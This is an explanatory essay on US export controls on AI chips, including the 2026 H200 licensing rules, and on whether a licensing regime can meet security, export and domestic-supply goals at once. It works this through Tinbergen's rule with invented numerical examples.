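# Export controls on AI chips and the limits of one policy instrument for several goals

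## AI chips, export licences and the three goals set for them

Export controls on AI chips require companies to get the United States government's permission before selling the most powerful AI processors to certain foreign buyers. The government introduced the first of these controls, aimed at China, in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. Officials expect this one policy to hold back a rival, keep American chip companies selling around the world, and protect supply and innovation at home. A rule from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen suggests that a single policy can't be expected to achieve all three goals.

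### The chips and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images for games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the design suits AI because the core of a model's work is multiplying grids of numbers, and a GPU does many of those multiplications at the same time. Nvidia, an American company worth $4.5 trillion in early 2026, dominates the market. Its American competitor AMD now matches or beats it on some measures of raw speed, but most AI developers already write code for Nvidia's software, which keeps customers with Nvidia.

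Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demands of large AI models double every 6 to 10 months. The best Nvidia chips double their speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI, about every 17 months. Developers have to close the gap largely by buying more chips, so a government that wants to limit a country's compute (its total processing capacity for AI) has to consider how many chips reach the country as well as how good each one is.

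Very few firms can supply AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Each chip needs a stack of very fast memory beside it, and American and South Korean companies lead in making that memory, though Chinese producers are catching up. The factories depend on specialised machines from a handful of suppliers, among them ASML in the Netherlands, whose equipment prints the circuit patterns, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Export controls are conceivable only because there are so few suppliers. Since the chips are made in Taiwan, American controls also have to cover goods made abroad. They do this through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over certain foreign-made products if American technology went into them.

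### One application from start to finish

Nvidia wanted to sell 75,000 of its H200 chips to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, and got approval. The U.S. government's power to block such a sale comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The act directs the Secretary of Commerce to require licences, and allows the Secretary to attach conditions to them, suspend them or revoke them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the licences.

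Nvidia first has to classify the chip. The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply–accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply–accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two operations. A chip that performs 500 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000, which is roughly the H200's score. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. The strictest control category begins at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's score, or at 1,600 for a chip with high processing performance relative to its area.

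The licence requirement also depends on the destination and the buyer. China is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under an American arms embargo, so the sale needs a licence. It would need one even if the chips were going to Frankfurt. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the requirement applies to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, for every destination outside the United States.

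Much now depends on the standard of review. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it, while under case-by-case review they judge each application on its facts. Officials can grant a licence under the first standard and refuse one under the second, but the standard affects who applies. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review and expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

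The chips for Alibaba qualify for the more lenient standard because they fall below set limits on processing power and memory speed, they would go from the United States to a user inside China, and Nvidia can certify that conditions on supply, security and use are met. Without the certification, the application would face the presumption of denial, as would an application to send the same chips to an Alibaba data centre in a third country.

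Nvidia applies for an export licence through BIS's online system. BIS then decides together with other agencies, and the statute names the Departments of State, Defense and Energy as the ones to consult. If the licence is approved, an independent American laboratory must still test a sample before each shipment leaves. In practice, the process seems to have been rushed. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, from The Information, cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

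An export licence permits a sale but does not guarantee one, and far fewer H200s have been shipped to China than approved. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS records showing that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved about a quarter of them between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes's *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were each listed for 75,000 chips from Nvidia. The committee pointed out that the Department of War lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. However, the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), and Nvidia has since stopped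 selling them there.

### The rules since 2022

- 7 October 2022: BIS issued the first controls, whose history it recounts in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They caught chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, which shut Nvidia's A100 and H100 out of China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, close copies with slower connections.
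- October 2023: BIS tightened the thresholds and barred those two chips as well.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, which would have put most of the world under a tiered licensing system.
- May 2025: After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.
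- April to July 2025: The administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits, and three months later told Nvidia it could resume them, according to Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with the government taking 25% of the sales.
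- 15 January 2026: BIS put that decision into its rules by moving the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: A new rule brought in licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

Congress may soon add to the list. In January 2026 a House committee backed banning sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least two years and giving Congress a say over other sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which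 draws partly on Bloomberg.

The lawyers at Morrison Foerster see a long-term trend towards tighter control, "albeit in fits and starts". That is fair for the rules as a whole, but the quality of chip that a Chinese company can hope to buy legally has fallen and then risen again. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best chip on sale in the United States with the best one open to export. Under the 2025 limits, the American chip had 23.6 times the processing performance. The H200 decision cut that to 3.54 times, the same gap they calculate for the original 2022 thresholds.

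### What officials want from the licence

Holding back a rival is the goal with the strongest basis in the statute. Congress wrote that the United States should restrict exports that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of American security, and that controls should "preserve the qualitative military superiority of the United States". The text does not name China, and it refers to military strength, not economic growth or AI. BIS went further in January 2026, when it wrote that the conditions on H200 sales were meant to stop the buyer's country from overtaking "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States" in advanced computing. Keeping a national lead in computing is a much broader goal than keeping chips out of weapons programmes.

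The second goal, selling abroad, appears in the same policy section. Congress declared that national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, and that such leadership "requires that United States persons are competitive in global markets". Officials now express this goal more enthusiastically. Announcing the January rule in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler argued that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In November BIS announced a rule on rented computing power that makes some sales harder. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". It describes the United States as committed to "promoting the global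 adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security.

On protection at home, ECRA directs the President to "strengthen the United States industrial base" and to maintain American leadership in "foundational technology that is essential to innovation". The January rule turns part of this into a requirement for exporters, who must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.

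Congress seems to have wanted export controls to serve all of these goals at once. The last paragraph of the policy section allows the government to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Read literally, that would require every control to serve military advantage, competitiveness, alliance commitments and transparent administration together. A looser reading, which requires only that the system as a whole serve them, is more workable. On either reading, the law gives licensing several purposes, so later officials did not create the problem of balancing them. Fergusson and Kerr (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, describe the balance between security and export competitiveness as a difficulty that Congress and the executive have faced for decades.

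### The argument in premises

In Tinbergen's rule, a target is a measurable outcome that a government wants, such as a limit on China's compute. An instrument is something the government can set directly to affect its targets, such as a tax rate or a quota. Instruments are independent if they affect the targets in different proportions, so that one cannot replace another.

1. To reach several separate targets, a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets.
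2. The licence is one instrument.
3. Holding back China, sustaining exports and protecting domestic capability are separate targets, and they pull against each other: a setting of the licence that serves one does worse by another.
4. Therefore the licence cannot meet all three.

The Alibaba sale shows why people find this argument persuasive. If BIS approves it and the chips ship, Nvidia earns revenue, a leading Chinese AI developer gains 75,000 good processors, and factory time in Taiwan that an American order might have used goes to a Chinese one. If BIS refuses, all three effects reverse. Either decision changes all three outcomes together, and neither gives officials what they want on every one.

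But BIS set a performance ceiling, a condition on supply to American customers and a list of forbidden users, rather than giving a plain yes or no. Each of these might count as a separate instrument, and if so, the second premise is false as it stands. It is harder to judge from the text of a rule whether they are independent of one another.

Politicians disagree about the third premise. When the administration opened the way for sales of the H200, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that licences for it would be "deeply at odds with the policy that Congress articulated in ECRA", according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from the Office of Rep. Meeks. They treat the goals as conflicting and put security first. The administration presented the same sales as a way "to strengthen national security". The statute gives this position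 some support, because Congress listed competitiveness as a requirement of security. If selling chips to China does make the United States safer, two of the goals align and the licence has fewer competing goals to serve than the argument assumes. Whether such sales make it safer depends on how Chinese buyers and chipmakers respond to them, which the statute can't settle.

The conclusion depends on the word "generally" in the first premise. A government that must hit an exact figure for every target is in a different position from one that would accept a decent result on each. None of the official statements gives a figure for how far behind China should be or how much Nvidia should sell abroad. The January rule comes closest by capping each product's shipments to China at half the volume that American customers have received, but this is a limit on trade rather than a measure of success.

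## Tinbergen's rule and what it proves

Jan Tinbergen built statistical models of the Dutch and American economies in the 1930s and became the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau in 1945. A forecaster enters tax rates and public spending into such a model to calculate the resulting employment. A minister who has already chosen a level of employment has to run the model backwards to find the tax rate that would produce it. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, treats economic policy as this reversed problem, in which the targets are known and the instruments are unknown. His book *On the Theory of Economic Policy*, from the same year, set out when the problem has a solution. Its ideas spread quickly among Dutch economists. Theil (1956), in an article also called *On the Theory of Economic Policy*, wrote that it was hard to find an earlier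 systematic analysis "so clear and simple".

### The algebra

The rule assumes that targets respond to instruments in straight lines, so that doubling the change in an instrument doubles its effect. That is reasonable for small changes and riskier for large ones. The government's problem then looks like this:

y = Ax + b

Here y is the list of targets and x is the list of instruments. The list b gives the value each target would have if every instrument were zero. A is a table of effects, with a row for each target and a column for each instrument. Each number in the table is the change in that row's target when that column's instrument goes up by one unit.

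If the table has as many columns as rows, officials may be able to solve for the settings they need:

x = A⁻¹(y − b)

A⁻¹, the inverse of A, is a second table that undoes the effects of the first. *Policy Games, Policy Neutrality and Tinbergen Controllability under Rational Expectations* (Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella, 2008) shows that it exists only if there are as many instruments as targets and A has full rank.

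The rank of A is the number of independent directions in which the instruments can move the targets. Suppose a government has three targets, so that any combination of their values is a point in three-dimensional space. With one instrument, the government can move only along a line through that space. A second instrument lets it move anywhere on a plane, provided that the instrument moves the targets in different proportions from the first. If the proportions are the same, the government is still confined to the line and the rank stays at one. The government can reach every point in the space only if the rank is three.

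So a government can hit any values for its targets if and only if the rank of A equals the number of targets. The rank can't exceed the number of instruments, so the government needs at least as many instruments as targets, which is the familiar version of the rule. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, point out that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a government may have enough instruments but find them "unable to generate separate effects". Extra instruments do no harm in this simple setting, because officials can fix the spare ones at any value and solve for the rest.

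The phrase "any values it likes" is important because a government with one instrument can't choose three targets freely. It can still hit three exact targets if they happen to lie on the line of outcomes the instrument can produce.

Fiscal and monetary policy, the two standard tools for managing demand, are a well-known case of two instruments that can count as one. Tobin (1990), in *On the theory of macroeconomic policy*, argued that they cannot deliver both full employment and stable prices. Apart from small and temporary effects through exchange rates, the two policies are collinear for these goals, meaning that both tools move employment and prices in the same proportions. HET Website's *The Burden of the Debt and Functional Finance* calls this kind of difficulty a "common funnel". In its example, government spending and the money supply both affect inflation only through total demand,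 so a government that uses one for output and the other for inflation will find them interfering with each other. Yet Tobin also held that the mix of the two policies has important effects on how output divides between investment and consumption. The same two tools are therefore independent for some pairs of goals but not for others, so the number of independent instruments depends on the targets.

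### A worked example

The numbers and the directions of the effects in this example are invented. The United States has one instrument, x, the number of AI chips (in millions) that it licenses for sale to a rival each year. Each chip sold brings American companies $25,000. The rival already has compute equal to a million chips, and every two chips sold to it leave American buyers with one fewer.

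- Export income = 25x (billions of dollars)
- The rival's compute = 1 + x (millions of chips)
- Domestic supply = 6 − 0.5x (millions of chips)

Officials want export income of at least 20, rival compute of at most 1.5 and domestic supply of at least 5.7.

| Chips licensed, x | Export income | Rival's compute | Domestic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 5.75 |
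| 0.6 | 15 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Required | at least 20 | at most 1.5 | at least 5.7 |

The income goal requires x to be at least 0.8, the compute goal requires it to be at most 0.5, and the supply goal requires it to be at most 0.6. The licence fails because no value of x meets all three goals.

If officials lower the income goal to 10, any x from 0.4 to 0.5 satisfies all three goals, so the failure isn't simply due to having three goals and one instrument. This is consistent with Tinbergen's rule, which is about fixed targets, meaning those a government must hit exactly. As fixed targets, an income of 10 and rival compute of 1.5 would still be incompatible, since the first requires x to be 0.4 and the second 0.5. "At least" and "at most" limits are easier to satisfy because each allows a range of settings, and the ranges may overlap.

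With a single instrument, each limit allows one range of x values, and if every two ranges overlap, all of them share some value. So if one instrument can't satisfy a set of limits, at least two of the goals must conflict. In the example, the income goal of 20 conflicts with both of the others. The limits on compute and supply never conflict with each other, since a smaller x helps with both, and adding more goals of that kind would not necessarily make the problem harder. Officials therefore learn more from checking whether any two goals are incompatible at the levels they have set than from counting the goals.

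Suppose instead that they insist on 20 and add a second instrument, a subsidy of s billion dollars to American chip companies. Industry income becomes 25x + s. At x = 0.5, exports bring in 12.5 billion, and a subsidy of 7.5 billion raises the total to 20 billion. The rival's compute is 1.5 and domestic supply is 5.75, so two instruments have met three limits. They still could not hit three exact targets, because domestic supply is 5.75 instead of 5.7. Reaching 5.7 would require a third instrument that takes 50,000 chips away from American buyers. No official would want that, so exact targets are the wrong model for goals like these.

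The subsidy works because it raises income without affecting the other two outcomes. An export duty might not add a second instrument in this way. Suppose the foreign buyer pays it on top of the price, the money goes to the Treasury, and each percentage point of duty reduces sales by 10,000 chips. A one-point increase then lowers industry income by 0.25, lowers the rival's compute by 0.01 and raises domestic supply by 0.005. Licensing 10,000 fewer chips would have exactly the same effects, so the two levers together would have a rank of one.

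Even when the instruments are independent, changing the target for one goal can require adjusting both instruments. If officials tighten the limit on the rival's compute from 1.5 to 1.3, they have to cut x to 0.3. Export income then falls to 7.5 billion, so the subsidy has to rise to 12.5 billion even though the income goal is unchanged.

The subsidy also helps only if the government's goal is income for the industry. Officials may instead want the rival's developers to use American chips and write their software for them. The goal is then x itself, say at least 0.8, and paying Nvidia's shareholders does not raise x. Selling 0.8 million chips puts the rival's compute at 1.8. To bring that down to 1.5, the government would need to reduce the rival's other compute, for instance through tougher action against smuggling that cut the initial 1 to 0.7. Domestic supply would be 5.6, so the government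 would also need a way to add 100,000 chips at home. This export goal therefore requires a different set of policies from the income goal, even though the two sound much the same.

### Flexible targets

Henri Theil dropped the idea that a government either hits its targets or fails. He listed the choice of target values among the problems Tinbergen had left open, along with uncertainty about data, the model and what other decision-makers would do. According to Acocella and colleagues, his solution was for the government to minimise a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each combination of misses would be. This always gives a best policy, even with fewer instruments than targets. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had earlier proposed something very similar, and wanted to find the right formula by interviewing policymakers.

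A common method is to square each miss, weight it and add up the results, so that one large miss counts for more than several small ones. With the original goals of 20, 1.5 and 5.7 and the licence as the only instrument, the best setting is about x = 0.73 if officials measure each miss as a percentage of its target and weight all three equally. Income is then 18.3 billion, about 8% short, while the rival's compute is nearly 16% over its limit and domestic supply is about 1% short. If officials give a miss on compute ten times the weight of the others, the best setting falls to about 0.58, which reduces the excess compute to about 5% but leaves income 28% short.

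A single licence can therefore serve three flexible targets, in the sense that there is a best way to set it. Whether the result is acceptable depends on the weights given to the targets, which are political judgements that can't be derived mathematically, so two officials who agree about every effect of a chip sale could still want very different numbers of licences.

Flexible targets weaken the conclusion that the licence can't do its job, but extra instruments can still help, since the government could use the subsidy to bring all the harmful misses to zero. However, a subsidy costs money, and if the government also cares about the budget, it has a fourth target along with its second instrument. Acocella and colleagues warn that once a policymaker includes the costs of using instruments in the loss function, the objectives always outnumber the instruments and full control becomes impossible.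 They would include such costs only where using the instrument involves a real loss, as a $7.5 billion subsidy surely does.

### Uncertain effects

Everything so far assumes that officials know the numbers in A. If they don't, the best policy generally uses every available instrument, even if there is only one target, as Brainard (1967) found in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*.

Two things change when effects are uncertain. The first is that it pays to be cautious. Suppose that income is the only goal and that a million chips bring in 25 billion dollars on average, but with a standard deviation of 10 billion. The more chips the government licenses, the more any error about the price matters. If m is the average effect, v its variance and g the gap to close, the setting with the smallest expected squared miss is

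x = mg / (m² + v)

With m = 25, v = 100 and g = 20, that comes to 0.69 million chips, compared with 0.8 million under certainty. Average income would be 17.2 billion. The government aims below its target of 20 billion because the benefit of closing the rest of the gap would not justify the added risk.

Using several instruments also helps. Suppose that each billion of subsidy raises industry income by a billion on average, that this effect is proportionally as uncertain as the effect of licensing, and that the two errors are independent. The best policy now licenses about 0.37 million chips and pays a subsidy of about 9.3 billion. The typical miss (the square root of the expected squared miss) falls from 7.4 billion dollars to 5.4 billion because the two errors partly cancel out. Tobin compared this to a portfolio manager's diversification. So Tinbergen's count is a minimum, and a government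 unsure of its instruments has reason to want more of them than it has targets.

The advice to be cautious is less general than the advice to diversify. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, considers an economy in which part of this year's outcome carries over into the next. Brainard's caution still holds if officials are mainly unsure how strong their policy is. But if they are more uncertain about how much carries over, the paper finds that the best policy may be more aggressive. That exception could matter for chips, which stay in use for years after the sale, though it is hard to say how many.

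### Matching instruments to targets

Tinbergen's rule is about whether a good combination of settings exists. It doesn't guarantee that a government will find it, especially if different agencies control different instruments and each watches only its own target. In *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, Mundell (1962) showed that two agencies with enough instruments between them can still make things steadily worse.

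His country has a fixed exchange rate and two targets, which are full employment without inflation and balanced international payments. Its instruments are the interest rate and the government's budget surplus. Raising either reduces spending at home, which cuts imports and improves the balance of payments. A higher interest rate also attracts foreign capital, so it improves the balance of payments more than a larger budget surplus that has the same effect on home demand.

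Suppose, using invented numbers, that raising either the interest rate or the budget surplus by one unit lowers home demand by 1. Raising the interest rate by one unit also improves the balance of payments by 3, while raising the budget surplus by one unit improves it by 1. The country starts with full employment and a payments deficit of 2, because its interest rate is one unit too low and its budget surplus is one unit too high.

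Suppose the finance ministry is responsible for the balance of payments and the central bank for employment. The ministry closes the payments deficit by raising the budget surplus by 2, which causes a recession. The central bank cuts the interest rate by 2 to restore employment, and capital leaves the country. The payments deficit is now 6, and after another round it is 18.

If they swap jobs, the central bank raises the interest rate by two thirds of a unit, which closes the deficit and causes a milder recession. The ministry then lowers the budget surplus by the same amount to restore employment. The deficit returns at only two thirds of a unit and keeps shrinking by a factor of three each round. The two cases differ only in the assignment, which is the matching of instruments to targets.

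Mundell concluded that "policies should be paired with the objectives on which they have the most influence". He called this the principle of effective market classification and considered it a necessary companion to Tinbergen's. Influence here is relative. In the example, both instruments affect employment equally, but the budget is assigned to employment because the interest rate is much more effective than the budget at meeting the other goal. The HET Website compares this to comparative advantage in trade.

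The principle matters less if one office controls every instrument and knows all the effects, because that office can work out the right settings directly. Mundell noted that his analysis could also help authorities who don't want to pair instruments with targets, since they can infer from the combination of problems whether each instrument is set too high or too low. For example, a deficit together with a recession means that the interest rate is too low and the budget surplus too high, though somebody still has to look at both problems together to see this.

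### When other players have targets too

The equation y = Ax + b describes a world that responds in the same way whatever the government does. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas objected that people and firms change their behaviour when policy changes, so effects estimated under an old policy may be wrong under a new one. For example, a forecast based on Nvidia's product range before the first chip controls would have missed the A800 and H800.

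Acocella and colleagues argue that Tinbergen's approach survives Lucas's objection, which many economists took as fatal, if one counts instruments and targets for every player. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues prove that the original condition for a single policymaker is unchanged when firms look ahead. Foresight can even help a government, because a policy announced for next year affects decisions this year. According to Acocella and colleagues, a patient government that makes credible announcements may reach its targets with fewer instruments than the rule requires. Credible announcements about chip controls would be hard for Washington to make because it has rewritten the rules so often.

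A foreign government is a harder case because it may want the opposite outcome. Acocella and colleagues consider players who share a target but want different values for it. If only one of them has as many independent instruments as targets, that player achieves the value it wants, and the other's policy is neutral, meaning it has no effect on the shared target. If both do, no Nash equilibrium exists, so for any pair of policies, at least one player would want to change its own given the other's. Even if the players agree on the value, many combinations of their policies would produce it, and they still have to settle on one.

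They give an example from international payments. One country's surplus is always another's deficit, so once all countries but one have chosen their balances, the last country's balance is already set. If every country pursues its own target, they can't all succeed, and unless one gives up its policy instrument, the result may be economic warfare. A two-country contest for the lead in computing has the same structure, because America's lead is by definition its rival's lag.

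In the invented chip example, let the rival make p million chips of its own, so that its compute is 1 + x + p. The rival wants its compute to be 3, and the United States still wants it to be 1.5. If the United States cares about nothing else, each side has one instrument and one target. The rival answers every cut in licences by making more chips, and the United States answers by cutting further. The United States can't license fewer than zero chips, so the process stops when it licenses none. The rival then makes 2 million chips and has the compute it wanted.

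When all three American goals are included again, the United States has one instrument for three targets, while the rival has one instrument for one target. The rival makes up any shortfall, so its compute is always 3. If the United States weights its goals equally, it licenses about 0.37 million chips and earns a little over $9 billion. If it drops the goal of holding the rival back, it licenses almost 0.8 million and earns nearly $20 billion. Licensing fewer chips therefore costs the United States about half its export income without reducing the rival's compute.

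That result depends entirely on the assumption that the rival can make as many chips as it likes. Suppose instead that its factories can produce no more than 0.3 million. The United States can then hold the rival's compute to 1.5 by licensing 0.2 million chips. Export income falls to 5 billion dollars, so reaching 20 billion takes a subsidy of 15 billion, twice as much as before, but all three limits can be met again. With the same two instruments but no cap on the rival's factories, the United States would still miss its limit on compute. Whether it can meet all three limits therefore depends on how many chips the rival can make for itself, which cannot be learned by counting instruments and goals.

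## Whether a licensing regime is one instrument or several

The worked examples so far treated the licence as a single number, the quantity of chips that officials approve each year. The real rules have many more settings. To get case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule for the H200 and similar chips, an exporter must supply nine certifications, and BIS could tighten or loosen most of them independently. If those settings affect the three goals in different proportions, the licence is several instruments and the second premise of the argument is false.

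### The January 2026 rule, clause by clause

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a performance ceiling that requires a chip to have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between a processor and its memory, often determines how fast a chip can run a finished model. Chips above the ceiling remain under a presumption of denial, which serves the goal of holding back China. The ceiling is just above the performance of AMD's MI325X, one of BIS's two example chips, so officials seem to have set it to fit products already on sale.

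The volume cap limits a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of its American shipments, measured in total TPP from the first American shipment to the date of the application. It also serves mainly to hold back China, by keeping Chinese imports of the product well below American purchases.

The certification on American orders and foundry capacity (production time in chip factories) is meant to protect domestic supply. It covers new and existing orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, not only the model going to China.

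Customer screening covers both the buyer and anyone who rents the buyer's computing power. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and that no forbidden party will get remote access. The exporter must also list the intended remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer must describe its screening procedures and physical security. If the buyer rents out computing power, its customers' trained models can't go to undisclosed users without permission from BIS. These requirements serve the narrower form of the first goal, keeping chips away from the Chinese military.

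A laboratory with no stake in the sale must test the chips in the United States. BIS can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and exporters who use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

The goal of promoting exports depends on the switch to case-by-case review, and each of these conditions offsets some of the increase in exports that the switch allows.

| Part of the rule | Goal it mainly serves | What it changes |
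|---|---|---|
| Performance ceiling | Holding back China | Quality of each chip |
| 50% cap | Holding back China | Number of chips |
| Supply and foundry certification | Domestic supply | Who gets chips first when they are scarce |
| Customer screening | Holding back China's military | Who uses the chips |
| Laboratory testing | Supports the ceiling | Accuracy of the exporter's claims |
| Case-by-case review | Exports | Chance of approval |

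### A worked case of the 50% cap

Let U be the number of chips of one model that American customers have received, C the number that have gone to China and Macau, and t the TPP of each chip. The cap requires tC to be at most half of tU. Both sides refer to the same model, so t cancels out:

C ≤ 0.5U

The cap in effect limits the number of chips, although BIS states it in processing performance. The figures below are invented and are in millions of H200 equivalents.

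| US shipments so far | China's own production | Most the cap allows | China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

When American customers buy another 400,000 chips, the cap rises by 200,000, but China's own production doesn't affect it. If officials want to keep China's total at or below 1.5 million chips, the cap works while Chinese factories make 200,000. Once they make 1.5 million, any exports would push the total over that limit, yet the cap still allows a million or more.

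The link to American sales makes more sense if the goal is a relative lead, because it limits China's H200 imports to half the number Americans have bought. But in the last row, China has 2.7 million chips and the United States has 2.4 million H200s, so even the relative lead depends on the newer chips that American buyers also own.

The cap also never falls, because it counts all shipments since launch. When American customers move on to a newer model, the limit for the old one stops growing. BIS can still refuse an application that falls within the cap, and it would have to do so to respond to Chinese production. It could also change the percentage. In the example, keeping exports at a million after American sales rise to 2.4 million would require a cap of about 42%.

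### Which conditions are independent

The number of these conditions that count as separate instruments equals the rank of the rule's table of effects. The table below continues the invented example, in which a chip sells for $25,000, every two chips sold to China leave American buyers with one fewer, and China currently buys 500,000 chips a year.

| Small change to the rule | Export income | China's compute | US supply |
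|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap by 10,000 chips | +$250 million | +10,000 | −5,000 |
| Raise the ceiling so that each chip is 2% faster | +$125 million | +10,000 | 0 |
| Reserve 5,000 more chips for American buyers | −$250 million | −10,000 | +5,000 |
| Move 10,000 chips from a military supplier to an online retailer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cap and the ceiling have the same effect on China's compute, so they partly duplicate each other. They differ in the other two columns because the example assumes that a chip that is 2% faster sells for only 1% more and takes no extra factory capacity. If price and factory use rose by the same percentage as speed, the second row would be identical to the first and the ceiling would add nothing. Real chips probably fall in between.

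Officials can set the number of chips and their speed independently in this example, so they can combine the two. If they allow 10,000 more chips but make every chip about 2% slower, China's compute stays the same, export income rises by roughly $125 million, and American buyers lose 5,000 chips. The second independent instrument lets officials advance one goal without harming another, though the third still suffers.

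The ceiling also affects what the chips can be used for, which total compute doesn't measure. Ten slow chips may do as much arithmetic as one fast chip, but they usually need more electricity and have to pass data among themselves, which is a particular problem when training large models. If officials mainly want to prevent the largest training runs, the ceiling is more useful than the table suggests.

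Reserving chips for American buyers has the same effects as lowering the export cap, so it is not a separate instrument. It is still useful because it restricts exports only when chips are scarce, while a fixed cap would restrict them just as much when they are plentiful. Officials therefore don't have to predict shortages.

Screening's entries in the table are all zero, and it is useless if the goal is to limit China's total compute, because chips sold to a retailer count toward that total just as chips sold to a military supplier do. But screening is the only condition that can limit the compute available to China's armed forces without changing total sales. Congress wrote about military potential and BIS about national computing capabilities, so whether screening counts as an instrument depends on whose goal one uses. Even for the military goal, screening may have less effect than it appears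 to, because a retailer that receives 10,000 Nvidia chips no longer needs 10,000 Chinese ones, which a military supplier can then buy.

On these numbers, the rule has a rank of two, meaning it works as two independent instruments for three goals. Counting military use as a separate goal raises the rank to three, but the number of goals rises to four. The licence is therefore more than one instrument, but far fewer than its nine certifications would suggest.

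### The Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had far more settings. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS meant the rule to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Gayed (2026) writes for investors and strongly dislikes the rule, but *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* gives a useful outline of how it sorted countries.

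A small group of close allies could buy freely, while China and other embargoed countries stayed shut out. More than 120 countries in between had national limits on how much compute they could import, which restricted how much could build up in places from which chips, or access to them, might reach China. Data-centre operators could apply to become "validated end users". BIS would vet them in advance instead of judging every shipment, so sales to trusted companies could continue. American cloud companies also faced limits on how much of their computing power they could put outside the allied countries, which helped keep capacity at home.

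A separate allocation for each country sounds like more than 120 instruments. To test this, suppose that a share d of the chips sold to a country ends up in China. If prices are the same everywhere, each million chips sold there has these effects:

- Export income: +25 billion dollars
- China's compute: +d million chips
- US supply: −0.5 million chips

Suppose the share of chips diverted to China, d, is 1% in one country and 10% in another. Moving 100,000 chips from the 10% country to the 1% country leaves income and American supply unchanged, while the number reaching China falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The two countries' allocations are therefore independent instruments, and sorting countries by risk lets officials reduce diversion without reducing total sales, which a single worldwide limit can't do.

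Selling to a third country doesn't add another instrument for these goals. If 5.5% of its chips leak, selling there has the same effect as splitting the sale equally between the first two countries. Sales to any other country are likewise equivalent to some combination of changes in sales to the first two, so all the allocations together have a rank of two. The rank would be higher only if the countries also differed in other ways that mattered to the goals, such as the prices they paid or how likely they were to buy Chinese chips instead.

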